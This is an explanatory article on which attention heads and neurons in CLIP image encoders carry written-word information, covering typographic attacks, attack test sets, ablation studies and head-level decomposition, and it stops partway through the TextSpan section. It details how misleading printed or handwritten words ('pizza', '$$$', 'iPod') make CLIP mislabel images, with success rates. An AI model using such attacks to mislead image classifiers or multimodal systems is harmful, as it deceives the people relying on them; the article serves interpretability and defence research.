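# Attention heads and neurons that carry written-word information in CLIP image encoders

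## How CLIP turns an image into a vector, and how a written word changes it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI announced in early 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length, and the two vectors point in similar directions when the phrase fits the picture. Engineers use this similarity to label photographs, search image collections and steer image generators. They also build the image encoder into chat models that accept pictures.

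The image encoder responds to words in a picture as well as to objects. OpenAI found that a string of dollar signs could make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank, and that handwritten notes often worked too. It called this a typographic attack, in which someone places text in an image and the model labels the image with the written word instead of the object shown. Several research groups have since searched the image encoder for the units that carry the written word, and some have switched those units off to see whether the attack still works.

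### Why training on captions rewards reading

The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes a training set of 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. At each step of contrastive training, the two encoders process a batch of N pairs, and the program computes all N × N similarities between images and captions. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the mismatched pairs. This objective does not distinguish between what a picture depicts and the text printed on it.

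Suppose a photo shows a jar labeled "peanut butter", and its caption also says "peanut butter". The jar's shape helps match the photo to its caption, but the training batch may include other jars, and the letters on the label identify the right caption. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) hypothesize that the network learns to treat written words and the things they name alike because text on products, signs and labels often appears next to what it names.

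Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support in *SCAM*. They photographed objects beside handwritten notes and tested ten models with the same architecture, each trained on a different collection of web data. Accuracy under attack ranged from 68.39% to 91.82%, so the training data matter a good deal. For one collection, accuracy was 88.72% with the plain version and 71.15% with the version labelled as filtered with CLIP. Such a filter keeps the image-caption pairs that an existing CLIP model scores as well matched, and a caption that repeats the words printed in the image would probably score well. The gap fits the hypothesis, but it is hardly a clean test because filtering also makes the collection smaller and changes its contents in other ways.

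### One image, from pixels to vector

Most current work uses CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT). The small version ViT-B/32, for example, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of squares, each 32 pixels on a side. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each square into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second learned vector that marks the square's place in the grid. The resulting 49 vectors are called patch tokens. A fiftieth token, the class token, starts as the same vector for every image, so it initially contains no information about the picture.

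These 50 vectors pass through 12 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network with one hidden layer). The attention block has 12 attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every position, each consisting of 64 numbers. To update the class token, the head compares its query with the keys at all 50 positions, and a softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The head then adds up the values in proportion to those weights, and an output matrix expands the sum back to 768 numbers. If most of the weight falls on squares that contain lettering, the head updates the class token mainly with the values from those squares. The MLP processes each position separately, without moving information between positions. The units in its hidden layer are the neurons of a vision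 transformer.

Neither block overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, write the state after layer *i* as

$$l_i = l_{i-1} + \mathrm{MHSA}(l_{i-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}\big(l_{i-1} + \mathrm{MHSA}(l_{i-1})\big)$$

where MHSA, multi-head self-attention, is the combined output of the layer's heads. The formula leaves out a normalization step that rescales the vectors before each block.

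After the last layer, CLIP keeps only the class token. It normalizes that vector and multiplies it by the final projection matrix to get an image vector of 512 numbers. A word in the corner of a photograph can therefore affect the label only if attention heads carry information about it to the class token, either directly from the patches that show the word or through other patches. For this reason, researchers looking for the units responsible have concentrated on heads.

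OpenAI also released older CLIP models built on ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and its first search for word-responsive neurons used one of them. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly its pattern appears at each place, and in these models a channel counts as a neuron. These models have no class token, and their only attention is in a final pooling layer, which forms a query from the average over the final map and uses it to combine all the places into the image vector. Attention heads can therefore select lettering only in that last layer, and the channels process it before then. Written words can mislead both designs. When Westerhoff and colleagues had models choose between the object's name and the written word, adding the word to the image reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's ResNet-50 from 97.76%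 to 36.61%, and that of its ViT-L/14 from 99.14% to 40.14%. Guessing would give 50%, so both models picked the written word more often than the object.

### From vector to label

CLIP can sort images into categories that nobody trained it to sort, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a phrase for each candidate, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each phrase into a vector. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, give the formula. For an image vector **x** and text vectors **w**₁ to **w**ₙ, the probability of category *i* is

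$$p(y=i \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{x})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(\cos(\mathbf{w}_j,\mathbf{x})/\tau\right)}$$

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP learned the temperature τ in training. Dividing by a small τ increases the differences between the cosines, and the softmax, the rest of the formula, turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1.

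The example below uses three candidates, invented cosines, and a τ of 0.01, which is close to the value in OpenAI's released models. The same photo of a dog appears twice, the second time with the word "pizza" on it.

| Candidate | Cosine, plain photo | Probability | Cosine, with "pizza" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.27 | 99.2% | 0.24 | 11.9% |
| cat | 0.22 | 0.7% | 0.20 | 0.2% |
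| pizza | 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.26 | 87.9% |

For the photo with the word, dividing the cosine similarities by 0.01 gives scores of 24, 20 and 26. Subtracting the highest score from each and taking exponentials gives e⁻² = 0.135, e⁻⁶ = 0.002 and e⁰ = 1. These sum to 1.138, so the highest score corresponds to a probability of 1/1.138, or 87.9%.

The image vector has moved only a little. It is still nearly as close to "dog" as before, and most of the change in the result comes from an extra 0.06 of similarity to "pizza", because at this temperature every 0.01 of cosine similarity multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A defence therefore only has to bring the similarity to "pizza" back below the similarity to "dog", even if some trace of the word remains. The result also depends on the list of candidates. If "pizza" had not been on it, the answer would have stayed "dog" and the test would not have detected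 the attack.

### Three senses of reading

When researchers write that CLIP reads, they may mean that it detects script, identifies a word, or represents what the word means. To detect script, CLIP only needs some part of the network to respond to lettering, and that part would respond equally to "pizza", "goose" and a watermark. To identify words, it must produce different vectors for different strings. To represent meaning, it must place an image containing the written word "playground" closer to photographs of playgrounds than it would without the word.

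Materzyńska and colleagues tested whether CLIP can identify meaningless strings. They rendered 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters on a white background, then used CLIP to match each image to its string among the text encoder's representations of all 20,000. CLIP matched 61.77% of the images correctly, compared with 76.38% for real English words. Familiarity therefore helps, but CLIP can evidently recognize the spelling of strings that were almost certainly not in its training data.

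To test for meaning, they compared images with images, without the text encoder. They ran the image encoder on ordinary photographs and on images of the written class names, then checked whether each photograph lay closest to the image of its own name. It did for 15.58% of photographs in Places365, a collection of scenes, and for 10.58% in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object photos. Chance is below 0.3% in both cases. When the text encoder was used for the class names, with the same plain wording, the model reached 37.25% and 56.72%. The image encoder therefore links written words to their visual meaning, though fairly weakly by this measure. Part of that link may still come from spelling, since a photo of a bakery may well have "bakery" on the sign.

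Detecting that an image contains writing can also be separate from identifying what the writing says. The same group trained a projection of CLIP's output to discard spelling and used it to guide an image generator with nonsense prompts. The pictures still had a texture like writing, but it looked less like the Latin alphabet. This is an impression from sample pictures and is weak evidence on its own.

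CLIP's success with nonsense strings implies that the text vector for "a photo of a pizza" carries information about the spelling of "pizza" as well as about the food. The written word could raise the cosine through either, so a successful attack does not show whether CLIP matched the word's spelling or its meaning.

### The attack test sets

Papers on this topic often use the same four test sets. Three contain photographs of real objects with real notes, and the fourth contains images with words added by software.

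| Set | Made by | Size | How the words were added |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | Azuma and Matsui | 1,000 photos, 100 object categories | Coloured tags bearing the name of another object in the set |
| Disentangling | Materzyńska and colleagues | 180 photos, 20 objects, 8 words | Sticky notes |
| PAINT | Ilharco and colleagues | 110 photos, 89 objects, 87 words | Notes placed on the objects |
| ImageNet-100 with added words | Each research group for itself | 100 classes, about 1,000 images per class | Software prints a wrong class name on the image |

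PAINT is named after a defence that Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested on those photos in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*. For RTA-100, Azuma and Matsui chose the lettering style, tag colour and pen colour at random beforehand, then took the pictures from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) instead describes RTA-100 as a mixture of synthetic and real images from a dozen existing datasets. That sounds like a description of all the data used in Azuma and Matsui's experiments, and their own account of RTA-100 is more reliable.

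The size of Disentangling also varies. The paper that introduced it gives 180 images in the text and 200 in a figure caption, while Azuma and Matsui count 171 images in 19 categories. Since 180 is 20 × 9 and 171 is 19 × 9, the smaller version probably lacks one object, though neither paper confirms this. The original paper reports 49.4% accuracy for unmodified CLIP, and Azuma and Matsui report 43.27%. Results on Disentangling from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

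Different papers add words to ImageNet-100 in different ways. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) prints a wrong label at a random location on each image in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial. Azuma and Matsui's version, which they used to train their defence, has different fonts, sizes of 20 to 40 points, eight colours and a thin contrasting outline. Printed words are a reasonable substitute for handwritten ones, but they are not equally hard. When Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the handwriting in their photos with typed text, accuracy fell further for every CLIP-style encoder in their main table, including from 40.14% to 26.61% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

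Small test sets give noisy results. PAINT has 110 photos, so each one changes the accuracy by 0.9 of a percentage point. If a model's true accuracy is about 60%, chance can move the measured figure up or down by roughly 9 points on 110 images, 7 on 180 and 3 on 1,000 (a 95% range, which treats the photos as independent). Testing two versions of a model on the same photos removes some of this noise, but a difference of two or three points on PAINT or Disentangling is still weak evidence that one version is better.

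### Attacked accuracy and clean accuracy

Attacked accuracy is the share of images with a misleading word in which the model still names the object correctly. Clean accuracy is the share of images without added text that the model gets right. A defence should raise attacked accuracy and leave clean accuracy unchanged.

Accuracy under attack needs to be compared with accuracy on clean images, because a model misclassifies some images even when they contain no written words. In Azuma and Matsui's tests, ViT-B/32 scored 62.02% on ordinary ImageNet images and 39.10% after they printed wrong labels on them, so about 38% of its answers were wrong before any attack. For RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT, the clean figure usually comes from different datasets, such as photographs of food or aircraft. Westerhoff and colleagues instead made a second version of each of their photos, with the writing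 covered in the note's own colour.

The fall from 62.02% to 39.10% is 22.9 percentage points, or 37 percent of the starting value. Papers in this field often write percentage-point changes with a percent sign. For example, Azuma and Matsui report a gain of 9.61% for a rise from 34.59% to 44.20%, which is 9.61 points, or 28 percent in relative terms.

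## Testing whether a neuron responds to written words

A simple way to test a neuron is to show the network a picture of a word and check whether the neuron's activation rises. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) included this test in their survey of the neurons in CLIP's ResNet models, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, and the typographic attack came out of the same work. They concentrated on the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, a ResNet-50 scaled up about four times. That layer has 2,560 neurons and feeds directly into the attention pooling layer.

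### Photographs, synthetic images and rendered words

Goh and colleagues ran a large collection of real images through the network and kept the ones that excited a given neuron most. If nearly all of them show spiders or Spider-Man, for example, the neuron gets a provisional label. This is quick, but the top images only show how the neuron behaves at the extreme. For a few neurons, the team therefore sampled images across the whole range from strong inhibition to strong excitation, and a person sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. They labelled more than 400 images for a neuron whose preferred word is "Ghana". Flags, country names and other national symbols dominated the strongest activations. The medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to correspond mostly to the ethnicity of the people in the picture, so the top images alone would have given a misleading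 description.

Feature visualization works without a collection of photographs. A program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the neuron's activation. When a neuron has several unrelated triggers, the result is often a jumble, or shows only one of them. The team wanted to see the written-word trigger separately, so they developed a variant that steers the image toward a theme such as text, faces or logos. They first trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the network's activations, to tell images on that theme from ordinary photographs. The probe used activations from the lower layers. They then searched for the image *x* that maximizes

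$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here *g* is the part of the network up to the probe's layer and *f* is the part from there to the neuron, so *f*(*g*(*x*)) is the neuron's activation. The vector *w* holds the probe's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gradient ∇*f* measures how strongly each intermediate feature would raise the neuron's activation. The second term is therefore large when the image contains features that are typical of text and also raise this neuron's activation. The simpler term *w*ᵀ*g*(*x*) would reward any lettering, and it gave much poorer images.

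For a neuron that responds to surprise, the text variant produced expressions of shock similar to "OMG!". Synthetic images can also contain words that nobody thought to try. An early visualization of a South Africa neuron included the word "Imbewu", which the team then learned was the title of a South African TV drama.

The most direct test uses plain pictures of words. A program renders English words one at a time, runs each picture through the network and ranks the words by how strongly they activate the neuron. The ranking matters because a neuron that merely detects lettering would respond about equally to every word. The response shared by all words can be large. When researchers compared the network's activations for pictures of "terrorism" and "Muslim", the cosine similarity was about 0.98, because both pictures showed black letters on white. After they subtracted the average activations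 over 10,000 rendered words, the closest word to "terrorist" that did not contain "terror" was "Muslims", with a similarity of 0.52. They reported this as a sign of bias in the model.

Rendered words also give a rough way to count neurons of a given kind. For 64 neurons in RN50x4 (2.5% of the layer), the top five words were all geographic, meaning place names, nationalities or currencies. In a broader census, the researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%. A neuron could count as interpretable in this census without responding to any written word.

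### Spider-Man, finance and "-ing"

Neuron 244, the Spider-Man neuron, responds to photographs of spiders and of people in the costume, to comic-book drawings and spider-themed icons, and to a picture of the word "spider". The animal, the character and the written word look nothing alike, so a shared visual pattern cannot explain these responses. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to topics in a language model, which group things that people tend to mention together. They contrast neuron 244 with a person-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier. That neuron responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

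Neuron 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The article also lists "price" and "cheap" among the words that activate its piggy-bank neuron, presumably the same one. Another neuron responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", but also to necklaces, so a high activation does not show whether the picture contains a bin, a word or a necklace.

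A few neurons in the same layer respond to spelling. One responds most strongly to strings that end in "-ing". Its response depends roughly on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the text into the string that it responds to most. It still responds when the text is rotated or in a different font size. The paper suggests that such neurons may help the network represent text that it cannot fully read.

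Similar spelling may also explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The team could not rule out coincidence, since there are many neurons and many possible overlaps. But if spelling is the cause, a neuron may respond to a written word partly because it shares letters with an unrelated word. A careful test would therefore include close misspellings and nonsense strings alongside real words.

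The team found no case in which the model connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. Arabic or Chinese lettering did activate the neurons for the matching region of the world, so the model could recognize the script itself.

### Adding words to photographs

If written words excite the same neurons as objects do, adding a word to a photo should shift the model's classification toward the object the word names. The team first tested this by putting handwritten wrong labels on common items, which often changed the classification. The best-known example is an apple with a note reading "iPod". Gizmodo reported that the model was more confident about the labelled apple than the bare one. The article gives no success rate for the handwritten labels.

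To measure how often the attack succeeded, Goh and colleagues used software to print text on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Every photo received eight copies of the text, in the same font and positions. The classifier was a linear probe for the ImageNet classes, and it labelled 74.2% of the photos correctly before the attack. An attack succeeded if the intended wrong class became the top answer. They excluded photos that the classifier had already given that label before the attack.

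The team found the attack texts "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons sensitive to particular words. They found others, including "pizza", "rifle" and "shark", with a brute-force search through short ImageNet class names.

| Intended class | Text on the photo | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
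| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks reached 97%. In one example, the classifier's top label for a photo of a Chihuahua was correct, with a probability of 17.5%. With eight copies of the word "pizza" on the photo, the top label was "pizza", with a probability of 83.7%.

The team chose these texts because they worked, so the rates describe good attacks rather than the effect of an average word. The rates differ a great deal for roughly the same share of changed pixels. The dollar signs are the weakest of the four attacks and failed more often than they succeeded across 1,000 photos. Vice's *ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper* lists a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and vaulted ceilings that the model took for piggy banks, and claims that this happened every time the dollar signs appeared. That may be true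 of the pictures OpenAI chose to publish. The success rates cannot be converted into accuracy under attack, because when an attack failed, the model may have already been wrong or may have switched to a third class.

The linear probe makes these results more informative in one respect, because a word on a photo cannot match a class through the spelling of the class name. The probe learned its classes from photographs and does not use the text encoder. "Meow" is not the name of a cat breed, yet it moved nearly half of the photos into the class "Siamese cat". The image encoder must therefore give the written word some of the features it gives to photographs of cats. The evidence from "trash" is a little weaker, since some bins in the training photos may have had the word on them.

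Written words can also help the model. *Pixels still beat text* describes an independent test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with pictures of handwritten class names pasted onto the images. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% without the pasted names to 100% with the correct name on every image. A defence that stopped the model from reading would remove this benefit as well as the errors that misleading words cause.

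### Does the attack depend on the neuron?

Printing "$$$" on a photo changes the activations of many neurons at once. OpenAI describes the piggy-bank attack as forcing the finance neuron (neuron 1330) to fire, but the attack tests changed only the picture. To test the neuron itself, a researcher would keep the dollar signs, reset the neuron to its value for the plain photo, and check whether "piggy bank" was still the top answer. If it was, the changes in other neurons would be enough for the attack to work.

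Goh and colleagues ran one similar experiment, on emotions. They fed the network a blank image and raised the activation of the neuron that seemed to contribute most to an emotion word. The score for that word went up, so a single neuron can raise the score for a concept. With a real image, however, several neurons may raise the same score, and the result may not depend on any particular one of them.

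The team also built a classifier that used only three neurons per ImageNet class on average. The correct class was among its top five answers for 56.4% of images. That is low compared with full classifiers but high for so few neurons, so a strong response in one of them could plausibly change a label. This is evidence that a few neurons can be enough to classify an image, but it doesn't establish whether the full network depends on them.

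Many things that CLIP recognizes have no neuron of their own. Combinations of neurons represent most of the people it can identify. OpenAI searched for a San Francisco neuron without success, although the model can often recognize photos of the city. Most written strings must also lack their own neuron, because CLIP identified most of 20,000 random strings in a test by Materzyńska and colleagues, and no layer has close to that many neurons. Switching off every neuron that clearly responds most strongly to one particular word would therefore probably leave much of the network's ability to read intact.

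### Tracing neurons in a vision transformer

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that two standard ways of measuring a neuron's role reveal little about the MLP neurons in CLIP's vision transformers. One is to measure direct contributions to the image vector, but the MLP layers add nearly the same thing for every image. The other is to switch off a single neuron, but this changes little because many neurons encode the same concept and others make up for the loss.

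Their alternative is to trace each neuron's influence through the attention heads of later layers. Suppose a neuron in layer 9 fires at a patch that shows lettering. It adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream of that patch. A head in layer 10 that attends to the patch then copies a transformed version of the vector to the class token. The second-order effect of neuron *n* in layer *l* on image *I* is the sum over all such paths:

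$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{m>l}\,\sum_{h,\,i} \Big(a_i^{m,h}(I)\,p_i^{l,n}(I)\Big)\Big(P\,W_{VO}^{m,h}\,w^{l,n}\Big)$$

The sums cover the later layers *m*, the heads *h* in each, and all positions *i*, with the class token at position 0. In the first bracket, *p* is the neuron's activation at position *i*, and *a* is the class token's attention weight on that position in head *h*. In the second, *w* is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, *W*<sub>VO</sub> combines the head's value and output matrices, and *P* is the final projection. If the activation is 2 and the attention weight is 0.3, the path contributes 0.6 times the vector in the second bracket. That vector is the same for every image. The version used in the experiments also accounts for the normalization steps.

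The experiments tested how much these paths matter using mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many images. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, computed the averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images, and ablated all the neurons of a layer together. Replacing only the second-order contributions of layer 9 gave an ImageNet accuracy of 29.6%. Replacing the layer's activations themselves and letting the later layers recompute gave 52.3%. As a rough baseline, Azuma and Matsui measured 62.02% for the intact model.

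Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference between 29.6% and 52.3% to self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for what is missing. The lower figure is useful for estimating what the neurons normally contribute, while the higher one is a better guide to what would be lost by switching them off in a deployed model, which would compensate in the same way.

Layers 8 to 10 had the largest second-order effects. In a larger model, ViT-L/14, the biggest drop in accuracy was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers. Ablating a single neuron's contribution on the 100 images where it was largest clearly lowered accuracy, while ablating it on images where it was small made little difference. The paper concludes that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. A neuron that responds to a particular written word could easily behave this way, and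 it would be hard to notice in photographs that rarely show the word.

A neuron's second-order effects on different images point in roughly the same direction, so one vector can summarize each neuron. This vector was approximated as a weighted sum of text-encoder vectors for either common English words or image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the words in the sum include "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and the images with the largest effects show cars and boats.

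Such a list describes the neuron's effect on the image vector, not the written words that excite it. "Yacht" appears because the neuron moves the image vector toward the text encoder's vector for "yacht", and finding this did not require showing the network a picture of the word. The paper prints lists for eight neurons, none of which clearly concerns lettering. The closest is neuron 1517, whose list includes "graffiti on a train", "bus" and "wheelchairs". Eight neurons are too few to rule out neurons for writing in a layer of 3,072. The paper does not include a proper search, which would apply the formula to rendered words and look for neurons with a large effect for some words and not others.

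The authors tested their descriptions by generating images meant to fool the classifier. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they looked for concepts that the relevant neurons associate with the wrong class. A language model wrote scene descriptions that combined these concepts with the right class, and an image generator turned them into pictures. On average, 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures were classified as "deer", compared with 0.3 when the authors chose neurons at random. For the other four pairs, the figure was between 5.3 and 8.0. The descriptions therefore capture something real about the neurons, though the attacks relied mainly on objects rather than writing. A few pictures may have contained writing, because the instructions to the language model suggested a sign with a city's name as one way to depict the city.

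The formula also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out a neuron's effect on attention in later layers. That effect could be important for reading. A neuron might mark a patch as lettering, and a later head might use that mark in its keys to direct attention to the patch. Without the neuron, the head might copy nothing from the word, yet the formula would count only the vector that the neuron itself added. Gandelsman and colleagues leave these effects on queries and keys to future work, along with interactions between neurons.

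### Pairing neurons with heads in a ResNet

This method does not work on the ResNet models in which the Spider-Man neuron appeared. A ResNet also adds the output of each block to a running sum, but it then sets all negative values to zero, so the final vector is no longer a sum of contributions from every layer. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, get around this by analysing only the last stage, from the final convolutional neurons through the heads of the attention pooling layer. At this stage the image vector does split into a sum:

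$$M(I) = \sum_{n=1}^{C}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{K} a_i^{h}(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

Here *z* is the input from neuron *n* at position *i*, *a* is the attention weight of head *h* for that position, and *W*<sub>VO</sub> with the superscripts *n* and *h* is the row for neuron *n* in the head's matrix. Position 0 holds the average over the whole image. Summing over the positions gives one contribution for each neuron-head pair.

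The main tests used RN50x16, which has 3,072 neurons in this layer and 48 heads, or about 147,000 neuron-head pairs. Replacing each pair's contribution with a single fixed direction, scaled for each image, left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. With one direction per neuron instead, accuracy fell to 66.9%, and with four per neuron it was still only 70.0%. A neuron's effect on the output therefore depends on which head passes it on. Most of the accuracy also comes from a minority of pairs, since keeping the strongest 20% and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by only about 5%.

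Some neuron-head pairs are more specific than the neurons they belong to. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, but its pairing with head 21 responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. The list of words describing this pair starts with "butterfly" and does not mention clothes. Another pair has "cnn" as its top word, while the paper describes the images that excite it as "people". The label might reflect news presenters, the channel's logo or the written letters, and telling these apart would require pictures of the plain word. Many pairs are also still polysemantic, so splitting neurons by head reduces polysemanticity but does not eliminate it.

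The method could help separate a neuron's response to written words from its responses to other triggers. The Spider-Man neuron's activation can be equally high for an animal and for the word "spider". But the heads weight places in the image differently, so one head might pass on the neuron's response to lettering while another passes on its response to animals. Comparing the pairs for neuron 244 on photographs and on rendered words would show whether this happens. Bu and Gandelsman used ImageNet photographs to measure accuracy and select their example images, and these photographs are not suited to that question.

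The heads in these pairs also differ from the text heads in a vision transformer because they receive lettering that the convolutional layers have already processed. The heads that Hufe and colleagues switch off are spread across the second half of a transformer's layers, and later layers can still use or compensate for what these heads write to the class token. Misleading words cause errors in both kinds of model, so the ResNet results are a good reason to look for similar units in transformers, but they do not show which transformer heads carry the words or how many do.

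## Splitting the image vector into contributions from each head

The image vector of a CLIP vision transformer is a sum that includes one term from each attention head. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this fact to work out what each head contributes. Each term has as many dimensions as a vector from the text encoder, so one can compare it directly with the vector for a phrase such as "a photo with the letter V". For one head in a late layer, the phrases that fit best were all about letters.

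### The sum over layers, heads and positions

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the class token's final state is its starting value plus the outputs of all the attention blocks and MLPs. The final projection matrix *P* can multiply each of these parts separately, which gives the image vector *M* for an image *I* as

$$M(I) = P z_0^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P A^{l} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P B^{l}$$

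Here *z*₀⁰ is the class token's starting vector, *A*ˡ is what the attention block of layer *l* adds to the class token, and *B*ˡ is what the MLP adds.

The attention output splits further, by head and by the position that the head copies from. The contribution of position *i* through head *h* in layer *l* is

$$c_i^{l,h} = a_i^{l,h}\, P\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

where *a* is the attention weight, *W*<sub>VO</sub> combines the head's two matrices, and *z* is the state of position *i* before the layer. Position 0 is the class token and the others are patches. A ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and 257 positions, so there are 98,688 of these terms for a single image. Adding them up over positions gives one contribution per head. Adding them up over layers and heads gives one contribution per patch, which can be drawn as a heatmap.

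The inner product of a term with a text vector of length 1 is the amount the term adds to the match between image and phrase. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the whole image vector, but this doesn't change the order of the labels because the divisor is the same for all of them. These amounts are direct effects, meaning they include what a head adds to the final vector but not what later layers do with the head's output.

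Layer normalization complicates the sum, because CLIP rescales the class token before the final projection. For a vector *x* whose entries have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the step is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\odot x \;-\; \left(\frac{\mu\,\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}-\beta\right)$$

with learned vectors γ and β and a small constant ε. Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the model once and record μ and σ. With those two numbers fixed, the first part is a plain multiplication, which they absorb into *P*. They divide the second part equally among all the terms *c*. The layers also normalize their inputs, but this only changes *z* in the formula above and leaves the sum intact.

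With this correction, the terms add up exactly to the image vector. Actually removing a head would change σ, which would scale all the other terms by the same factor. That should have little effect on which label scores highest.

### A toy example with two heads

Suppose image vectors had only two dimensions, and the text vectors for "dog" and "pizza" were (1, 0) and (0, 1). The picture shows a dog beside the written word "pizza". Two heads might make the following contributions, using invented numbers.

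| | Match to "dog" | Match to "pizza" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The answer is "pizza", although head A favours "dog" by a wide margin. Splitting head B's contribution by position shows which patches produce it. Suppose head B puts 80% of its attention on a patch with lettering, whose transformed vector is (0.05, 0.85), and 20% on a patch of fur, whose transformed vector is (0.3, 0.1). The lettering then contributes (0.04, 0.68) and the fur (0.06, 0.02), which add up to the head's total of (0.1, 0.7).

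Now suppose head B's average contribution over many ordinary photos is (0.2, 0.1). Replacing its actual contribution with this average changes the sum to (0.7, 0.2), and the answer becomes "dog". In a real model, the sum has far more terms. The text vectors are also not at right angles, so a head that raises the score for "pizza" will also slightly raise the scores for related labels.

### Which layers contribute directly

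Gandelsman and colleagues also used mean ablation to find out which parts of the sum matter. They replaced terms with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They changed only the terms in the final sum, so later layers still received the original outputs. The models were OpenCLIP versions, open reproductions of CLIP trained on about two billion image-caption pairs.

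| Model | Intact | MLP terms averaged | Class-token terms averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

The class-token terms are what the heads copy from the class token's own earlier state (position 0). For ViT-B/16, averaging both these terms and the MLP terms lowered accuracy slightly less than averaging the MLP terms alone, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here.

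The team then replaced the attention terms with their averages, layer by layer, starting from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it fell steeply. The direct contributions that distinguish one ImageNet photo from another therefore come almost entirely from late attention heads, and mostly from what those heads copy from the patches.

MLP neurons also affect the image vector indirectly, through later attention heads, and the direct sum counts this effect as part of the heads' contributions. Gandelsman and colleagues found that in ViT-B/32 the indirect effect is largest for neurons in fairly late layers.

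Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) ran a harsher test on OpenCLIP's ViT-L in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*. They set everything except the head terms to zero, which also removes the constant part that averaging preserves. Mean accuracy over ten datasets fell from 70% to 62%, and accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fell from 54% to 41%. Heads still account for most of the result, but the other terms matter more than the ImageNet figures suggest.

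Neither experiment used photographs with misleading words. A layer that matters mainly for reading could have seemed unimportant on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where any text is usually incidental.

### Labelling a head with TextSpan

The last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 64 heads between them. To find out what each one contributes, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan, which picks a short list of phrases for each head. The aim is a set of phrases 𝒯 whose text vectors explain as much as possible of the variation in the head's output:

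$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}\,(c_k - c_{\mathrm{avg}})\right\rVert^2$$

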